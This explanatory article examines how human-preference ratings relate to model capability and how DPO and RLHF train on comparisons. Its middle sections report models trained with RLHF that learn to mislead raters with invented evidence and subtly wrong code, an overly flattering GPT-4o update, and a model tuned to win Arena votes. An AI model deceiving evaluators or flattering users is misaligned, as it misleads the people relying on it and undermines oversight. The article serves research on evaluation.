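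In Gutierrez and colleagues' results, the correlation between one of the two preference models and the unweighted benchmarks falls from 0.33 for models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.15 for those with at least 70 billion. Even the tests that most closely resemble human voting don't reliably rank models of similar strength. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 recent models on Arena-Hard by having a language model compare each one's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent. An average of 0.48 means that the two rankings put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. A developer can't use a preference ranking, whether people or language models produced it, to determine which of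 two close competitors is more capable.

### Single voters and the crowd

An Arena rating averages many people's votes, so it may track capability quite well even if each vote contains very little information about it. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, doubt that the average represents anybody. They selected the 115 users, out of more than 13,000, who had voted at least 25 times in a set of Arena votes from 2023. They ranked 20 models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 when they computed the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 when they updated Elo ratings vote by vote. They conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's.

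Both figures come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why one is ten times the other. The two methods handle small numbers of votes differently. The average user asked 59 questions, which gives each of 20 models about six comparisons. Under the Elo method, every model starts at 1,000 points and moves by at most 32 per vote, so a model with few comparisons stays near the starting score. Bradley-Terry finds the scores that best fit the votes. If a model wins its only two comparisons, its best-fitting score has no upper limit, so two votes can put it at the top of that user's ranking. A user's Elo ratings are based only on that user's votes, so the method keeps models close to the starting score without drawing them towards the crowd's ranking. This conflicts with the explanation from Gârbacea and colleagues, who suspect that the Elo figure is too high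 because the method smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate.

A rough calculation suggests that sparse data alone could explain most of the apparent disagreement. The calculation assumes that all users have identical preferences and that the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, or about 140 Elo points for evenly matched models. Real differences between models would then make up $100^2/(100^2 + 140^2)$, or about a third, of the variance in one user's ratings. The correlation between those ratings and the true ones is the square root of that share, about 0.58. For a user with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.41. The observed 0.43 lies between these two values, although a different assumption about the true ratings would shift them.

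There is some evidence that users' tastes differ. Gârbacea and colleagues used the topics and writing style of each user's questions to predict that user's ratings of models, with 12% to 35% less error than by assuming everyone has average tastes. This would not be possible if the differences between users' ratings were pure noise. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose their prediction models' design based on results for those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users.

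People could prefer smarter models even if their tastes differ. If one user likes jokes and another likes tables, those preferences partly cancel in the average, so the average ranking may be closer to capability than any single user's ranking. To find out how much users' tastes differ, one could split each user's votes at random into two halves and rank the models from each. If a user's two halves agree with each other much better than with an equally small sample of other people's votes, users have stable tastes of their own. If they agree no better, sparse data explains the disagreement between users.

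## What else moves a rating

An answer can win a rater's vote for several reasons besides being correct. A simple way to model the choice is to add the reasons up. Let an answer's appeal to a particular rater be

$$u = a\,c + b\,f + d\,t + p + \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is how correct the answer looks to the rater, $f$ is length and formatting, $t$ is tone, including agreement with the user, $p$ is the rater's personal taste, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as a moment's inattention. The weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ are how much raters care about each part on average. The rater picks the answer with the higher appeal. Under a common assumption about the noise, the chance that one answer beats another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with everything except the noise as the score.

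Apparent correctness usually rises with capability, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes for the rater to find. It can also rise without a gain in capability if the model gets better at hiding its mistakes. Length, formatting and tone are easier to change, since a developer can ask for longer and friendlier answers in one line of a prompt. But they are still partly related to capability. A model with more knowledge has more to write, and its agreement with a true statement may come from that knowledge.

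Noise and differences in taste largely average out over many votes, but a developer can still exploit the noise. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each rated with a standard error of 10 Elo points, and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average.

The parts may also interact. For example, a table can make a correct answer easier to check, so better formatting may increase the effect of correctness on the rating.

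### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt by the group that started Chatbot Arena to separate the effect of style from that of content. Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the Arena's ordinary ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}.$$

Each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one respect: length in tokens, or number of headers, bold passages or lists. The calculation starts by dividing the difference by the sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, because 20 tokens are a larger share of a short answer. LMSYS then puts all four measures on a common scale. The regression estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the scores, so $s_A$ estimates how well model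 A would do if both answers had the same length and layout.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. A feature's weight can therefore include the effects of anything left out of the regression.

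The adjustment hardly affected the top of the ranking but changed a good deal below it. Models too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | with style control | Hard prompts | with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
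| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the smaller models in their families, fell furthest. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, had already questioned GPT-4o-mini's high rank, which few people would have predicted from its peak ability. After reading comparisons between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the writer pointed to GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks and to Claude's excessive refusals. Style control corrects for the lists but not for the refusals.

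The regression gives every model its own score, so it estimates the effect of length from how votes between the same models vary as their answers get longer or shorter. This helps separate the effect of length from the strength of models that tend to write long answers. But a model may write more on questions it knows more about, and LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. In those cases, style control also removes some real quality. Randomly assigning answer lengths would be a better test, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

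LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), from the same team under a new name, added emoji counts and five categories of tone assigned by a language model. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because, as LMArena suggests, some users ask a chatbot to insult them. With tone in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. None of the weights for tone exceeded 0.05, compared with 0.238 for length. That comparison may understate tone's effect, because a rare feature can have a small weight on a common scale even if it matters a lot where it occurs.

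Arena has since found other biases to correct for. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons in March 2026. In those votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias in May. A benchmark tracker's entry for *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026, so anyone correlating Arena ratings with capability needs to know which version they have.

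### What preference data contain

Style control only measures the features its designers thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find features instead. For each pair of answers, they represented each answer as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe the difference with a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

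In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Many of the refusals were appropriate, because the requests were harmful. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in which users had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. A refusal is weak evidence about whether a model could have carried out the request, so a cautious model can be considerably more capable than its Arena rating suggests.

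The same feature of an answer can raise its rating in one dataset and lower it in another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in the Arena, but hurt it among the crowdworkers whose comparisons Bai and colleagues collected. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question also lost 14 points with those crowdworkers. A model that answers "I don't know" may therefore get a lower rating than one that guesses, even if both have the same knowledge.

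Movva and colleagues also found that annotators' tastes clearly differ. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Yet they estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A model that wrote in paragraphs to suit this minority would get a lower average rating for reasons unrelated to its capability.

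Correctness is largely missing from these results because Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, programming and other questions with objective answers. They expected correctness to dominate the votes on such questions, and they doubted that their numerical representation of the answers could capture correctness. The study is good evidence that style and refusals matter, but it can't show how much they matter compared with correctness.

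Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 Arena comparisons, told it which answer had won, and asked it why. They merged similar reasons into 21 categories, and most votes fell into more than one. Clarity appeared in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. Accuracy may matter more than its share suggests, because the instructions asked for the most likely *stylistic* reasons. The reasons are also a language model's guesses about why people voted. Fifty human raters, who also knew which answer had won, selected the suggested reason more than 70% of the time, which makes the reasons plausible but doesn't show that they were the voters' own.

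Vodrahalli and colleagues then ranked the models separately on the votes in each category. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 and Alpaca 13B, a small early chatbot that isn't in the overall top six. PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. These results are partly circular, since GPT-4o is more likely to give conciseness as the reason for a vote when the winning answer is short, so models that write briefly will tend to win the votes in that category. At least some of the model names in the table also look wrong, because it includes Claude 3.5 models, which came out after the votes. Still, a team that asks raters for the more concise answer can expect a different ranking from one that asks for the more useful answer.

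Other studies of preference data report weaker effects of style. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a limited influence on their own, and that refusals don't distinguish chosen from rejected answers very well. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that annotators favoured longer answers in all three datasets it compares, but less so in the arena data. They favoured politeness in the other two datasets but were indifferent to it in the arena data. The Arena's style weights therefore may not hold for other groups of raters.

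### Agreement with the user

Many researchers worry that raters reward models for telling them what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on comparisons in which the user had made a claim. A language model scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from a firm challenge to explicit endorsement. The share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in the Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

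Part of this preference is probably for correct answers. When the user's claim was factual and valid, the difference was more than 14 points in both the Arena data and Bai and colleagues' data. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in the Arena, 3.4 in Bai and colleagues' data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters seem willing to reward agreement with such claims, but annotators for Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, don't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Even a weak preference can matter, though, if the developer repeatedly rewards a model for satisfying it during training.

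In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, tests on a small group of users had suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but the example shows that users can favour a version that its developer soon considers worse.

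### Higher ratings without more capability

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues finetuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks, these models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the ChatGPT answers they were trained on. Training on more of these answers didn't help much, but starting from a larger base model did. The crowdworkers largely failed to notice that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge.

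Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied a more worrying case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, people approved more of the answers, but no more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some answers cited selective or invented evidence, and some programs were wrong in ways that simple tests didn't reveal. In terms of the sum, the training raised apparent correctness directly, and style control doesn't include a term for apparent correctness.

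A developer can also train a model specifically to win comparisons. In April 2025, Meta entered an "Experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena, where it reached second place. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules, and added the public version, which TechCrunch reported came 32nd. LMArena's statement gives no benchmark scores for the experimental version, so the two versions may also have differed somewhat in capability. But that is unlikely to explain the whole 30-place gap, particularly since the experimental version also fell when LMArena controlled for tone.

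### When raters can see capability

The effect of capability on a rating depends partly on the questions people ask. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly, but the stronger one is right on 90% of hard questions and the weaker one on 60%, with independent mistakes. Raters always recognise a correct answer and toss a coin when both models are right or both are wrong. On hard questions, the stronger model alone is right 36% of the time and the weaker alone 6%. The stronger model also wins half of the remaining 58%, so it wins 65% of comparisons, a lead of about 108 Elo points. If only one question in ten is hard, the same model wins 51.5% of comparisons overall with the same raters, and its lead shrinks to about 10 points. This could explain the plateau above 13 billion parameters in Askell and colleagues' comparisons.

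The Arena team has tried to deal with this by separating harder questions. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a separate ranking for more complex and demanding requests. In November 2025, the team added Arena Expert, which is limited to the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert and general ratings of 139 models, both with style control. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1,465, a difference too small to mean much. On expert prompts, Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440. The 105-point gap implies that Opus would win about 65% of direct comparisons on those prompts.

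Such a gap also takes far fewer comparisons to detect. About 45 direct comparisons are enough to distinguish a 65% win rate from an even match at the usual 95% confidence level, while a 5-point gap requires about 18,500.

LMArena chose that pair because it shows an unusually large change. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9, which fits the idea that expert prompts reveal reasoning ability. But Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and only 52 with it. Experts may also have their own tastes, and the comparison changes both the questions and the voters. The expert ranking clearly separates some leading models that the general ranking doesn't, but showing that capability explains the separation would require a comparison with benchmark scores.

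Questions with checkable answers should also help. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from the Arena. It used language models to score the answers on twelve qualities, then examined which scores best predicted the human votes. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The paper defines plausibility as sounding right whether or not the answer is true, so voters seem to respond both to whether an answer is correct and to whether it sounds correct. The two usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate in ordinary votes.

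In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or time. The professionals who graded GDPval had both, and they could tell successive generations of models apart. Wen and colleagues' raters had 3 to 10 minutes and accepted many wrong answers, even though the questions had checkable answers.

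By 2026, Arena was also using evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks models on longer tasks partly by what users do, such as downloading the finished file or correcting the model. In September, Arena observed that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections than other models. Users' behaviour may therefore still distinguish models when a single vote hardly does, although users correct only the mistakes they notice.

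## How a comparison carries capability into a trained model

Raters miss many mistakes and respond to length and tone, so one choice between two answers is weak evidence of which model is more capable. Training on such choices could still raise a model's capability, because each comparison also includes two complete answers, and most of what a model can learn from the comparison is in those answers.

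### One bit and two texts

A label that records A or B holds at most one bit of information, and usually much less than that about which model is stronger. Suppose that either model is equally likely to be the stronger one, and that raters choose the stronger model's answer with probability $p$. One label then holds

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which model is stronger. At a win rate of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, that is about 0.06 bits. At 90% it is about 0.53. Even if every label held a full bit, the labels on the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected would fit into 15 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 2,500 words. That leaves little room for medicine or programming.

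The two answers in a comparison contain far more information than the rater's choice between them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 440 tokens per answer in the preference data behind Tülu 3, an openly published chat model. If a model gives each of those tokens a probability of one half, each token carries one bit that the model could not predict, and the two answers together carry about 880 bits. Most of those bits concern wording unrelated to capability, but some concern facts or steps in an argument.

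One of the pairs that Geng and colleagues print has two answers to a school maths problem. Dani brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 students, including herself, with a teacher and a teacher's aide. Three students are ill, and everyone else gets one cupcake. How many are left? Both answers correctly give 30 cupcakes and 24 students. The better answer adds the two adults and gets 4, while the other leaves them out and gets 6.

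The text of the better answer contains the missing step. The label only determines that training moves the model towards the answer that includes the adults and away from the one that leaves them out. If the label were reversed, the same two texts would train the model to leave out the adults. Labels can therefore contain very little information about capability and still greatly affect what a model learns, as long as they pick the better answer more than half the time.

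### The training step

DPO makes the separate roles of label and text easy to see. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The answer's score, $\hat r$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is low when the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these scores, makes the rater's choice probable.

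Each training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of the update, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it scales the update according to how well the model already orders the pair. At the start, both scores are zero and the factor is 0.5. It drops to 0.12 if the chosen answer's score is already 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this factor.

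In the formula, the label only determines which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. At the start of training, swapping them only reverses the direction of the step. Everything else about that direction comes from the two texts and what the model already knows.

A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, so the bracket is a sum over the chosen answer's tokens minus a sum over the rejected answer's tokens, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that if two answers open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly, because the same word after the same text has the same gradient. If both cupcake solutions had opened with an identical calculation of the 30 cupcakes, that calculation would not have affected the step. Once the answers diverge, even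 identical words follow different text, so their terms cancel only in part.

Supervised finetuning follows the gradient of the chosen answer alone, so the model learns to copy everything in that answer, including its faults. If a weaker model wrote the answer, copying it will probably make a stronger model worse. Training on a comparison subtracts the gradient of the worse answer from that of the better one. When weaker models wrote both answers, this removes much of what the two share and leaves the direction from the worse to the better. Moving the model in that direction may make it better than either answer.

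The subtraction can also do damage. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that DPO penalises every token of the rejected answer, including correct arithmetic. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), the gradients of two answers overlap more when the answers share more similar tokens, and a training step may then make both answers less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3, the loss improves as much as if the first had risen by 2 and the second had not changed. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse.

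Dutulescu and colleagues reduced the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients agreed with those of chosen answers. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, their method scored 0.97 points higher on average than standard DPO. In that case, penalising useful tokens reduced performance modestly. Standard DPO also deteriorated sharply as they lowered $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

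The same mathematics explains why training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. For a true score $r$, Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model under the DPO objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\; e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta}.$$

A score difference of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A short training run produces a smaller change in the same direction, whether raters preferred the answer for its arithmetic or its layout.

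### Learning a score first

RLHF has the same objective but optimizes it differently. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual preference model as a copy of the finetuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a score. It can therefore score an answer using what the language model has already learned about arithmetic or medicine. Its loss is also $-\log\sigma$ of a difference in scores, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels, and the preference model learns from what distinguishes the two answers.

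After that, the language model trains on its own new answers instead of the texts that people compared, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The language model itself has to produce the correct step in a new solution, and the preference model has to recognise it.

Suppose a model solves problems like the cupcake one 30% of the time. It writes two solutions, and when exactly one is right, the preference model scores the right one higher 80% of the time. The higher-scoring solution is then right about 43% of the time ($0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.8$). A model that learned to answer like its own higher-scoring solutions would improve from 30% to 43%, even though nobody gave it new solutions to copy. If the preference model scored the right solution higher only half the time, the figure would stay at 30%. If it scored the wrong one higher 80% of the time, perhaps because wrong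 solutions sounded more confident, the figure would fall to 17%.

This route can produce better answers than any the raters saw, because the language model can generate answers that weren't in any comparison. But the algorithm has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves. The route also depends on the preference model having learned to recognise correctness rather than something that usually accompanies it.

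### Training a stronger model on weaker answers

If the difference between two answers matters more than their quality, a model should be able to improve from comparisons between answers worse than its own. Geng and colleagues tested this in several experiments. They call the quality gap the delta, and they hypothesize that training on it can improve a model even when imitating the chosen answers would not.

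They began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They removed all answers from models with Chatbot Arena ratings above 1,100. That is just below the rating of Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker of the two models they wanted to improve. They then trained each model in two ways, once with DPO on the remaining pairs and once by imitating only the chosen answers. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

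| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on chosen and rejected answers | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the 8B model to imitate the weak answers lowered its score by almost eight points, while training it on comparisons between those answers and even worse ones raised it by 0.6. Most of that gain came from two tests of instruction following, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. On the other six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness and code, the 8B model improved by only about 0.1 points on average, and the 3B model by about one point. GPT-4 chose the winners, so although the answers were weak, the labels came from a much stronger model than any that wrote them.

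The next experiment used no judge. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B answer the same 50,000 prompts, and labelled the 8B model's answer as better every time. They then trained the 8B model on these pairs with DPO, so it had written every chosen answer itself. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when they trained the model only to imitate its own answers. Both DPO runs used the same texts, so the 1.1-point difference between them must come from the labels or from chance. All of these differences are small enough for chance to matter.

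The largest gains came from a test on a realistic training recipe. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to about 270,000 prompts and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Many of the answers came from models with around 70 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the answers with those of two small models from one family, always labelling the larger model's answer as better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

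| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The Qwen pairs matched the more expensive recipe. The 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers kept the best of several runs, as Tülu 3's developers had. More than a third of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. But scores on the other ten benchmarks rose by more than four points on average, so the training did more than make the model's answers appeal to a judge.

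Some of this gain may still have come from copying the chosen answers. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the Tülu model overall but much better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH against 31.2, so the Tülu model could have risen to 42.6 on that test by copying alone. The pairs from the two smallest models are a clearer case. On GSM8K, the school maths test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the 0.5B model 39.2. Training on pairs of their answers raised the Tülu model from 76.0 to 79.8, so it improved by learning from comparisons between two models that were worse than it at these problems.

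Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gain increased with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the Tülu model's own, improving them further added little. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with the 32- or 14-billion one made the Tülu model worse. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during that training. The researchers suspect that this hurts most when both are much better than the model's own, because the model learns to avoid good answers.

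### Why the errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. Each question is a random vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and the correct answer is yes if $x$ is within 90° of an unknown direction $\theta^*$. A model is also a direction, and the closer it is to $\theta^*$, the more questions it gets right. A model 36° from $\theta^*$ answers 80% of questions correctly.

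Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, answer every question, and a student learns to prefer the answers of the better teacher, $\theta_c$. When the teachers agree on a question, the two gradients cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher's answer, even if that answer happens to be wrong. Averaged over all questions, the student moves in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Each teacher can be split into a part along $\theta^*$ and an error at right angles to it:

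$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the teacher's angle to $\theta^*$. The better teacher has the larger $\alpha$, so the first term always points the right way, however bad both teachers are. The second term is harmful if it reinforces the student's existing errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so random errors by the teachers rarely line up with those of the student.

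In the paper's example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. If the errors of all three are unrelated, the formula implies that the student reaches at most about 80.2%. If the student keeps moving in the same direction, the teachers' errors accumulate and its accuracy eventually falls to about 57%.

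The student can do much better if the two teachers share their errors. Suppose the weaker teacher errs in the same direction as the better one, but further, and the student's own error is still unrelated to theirs. Subtraction then removes most of the error, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason why two sizes of the same model make useful pairs, since they probably share many mistakes and habits. It also suggests that the method should fail when a labeller has a consistent bias, because the bias adds an error in the same direction to every pair, and the student may already lean that way.

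### Amplified headings

The process does not require a difference in capability. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B to include bold headings in its answers, then trained it on answers with different numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
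| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model that learned to prefer three headings to two wrote 81.1 headings on average, although none of the training answers in that run had more than three. In one published example, it put almost every word in bold. The labels marked three headings as better than two but set no upper limit.

A person who preferred three headings to two would presumably not want 81. Responses could also become longer than raters want, although raters tend to favour length. Style may even be easier to amplify than capability, because a model that can write one heading can write a hundred. Amplification alone lets a model answer harder problems correctly only if it already has most of the skill they require.

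The training can also pass on differences that nobody intended to teach. Qwen 2.5 3B is more capable than the 1.5B model but easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. Its resistance averaged 57.6 on three jailbreak tests, compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. After the Tülu model was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers, its resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the Qwen pair probably explains only part of the drop. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which both datasets share, explain much of the rest.

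### Results from other model pairs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, repeated the test with newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers to 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K, again labelling the larger model's answer as better. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5 on four benchmarks. Pairs from Llama 3.2 (3B over 1B) raised this to 73.3, pairs from Qwen3 (4B over 1.7B) to 74.7, and pairs from DeepSeek-R1 (7B over 1.5B) to 77.2. All the models that wrote the answers had lower averages than Qwen3-8B. A second trained model, Tülu3-8B, also improved with each of the three sets of pairs.

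All four benchmarks have checkable answers, so a judge's taste cannot explain the gains. With the DeepSeek pair, Qwen3-8B also improved outside school mathematics, rising from 42.1 to 46.5 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and from 78.5 to 81.8 on MMLU. The training may have taught the model to work more carefully, or just to finish its answers, but it probably didn't teach it any science. Of 60 GPQA errors that Sun and colleagues sampled from the model after this training, 35 were failures to end the answer or put it in the required format, so a benchmark score can depend a good deal on such habits.

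The gains were smaller on questions the model had to answer by searching Wikipedia. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 50.7 to between 50.9 and 53.7, depending on the pair. For this task, Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with a method that also imitates the chosen answers, because DPO had made the model break the required format more often. Imitation alone does not explain the gains, because training the model only to imitate the chosen answers from Qwen3-4B made it worse.

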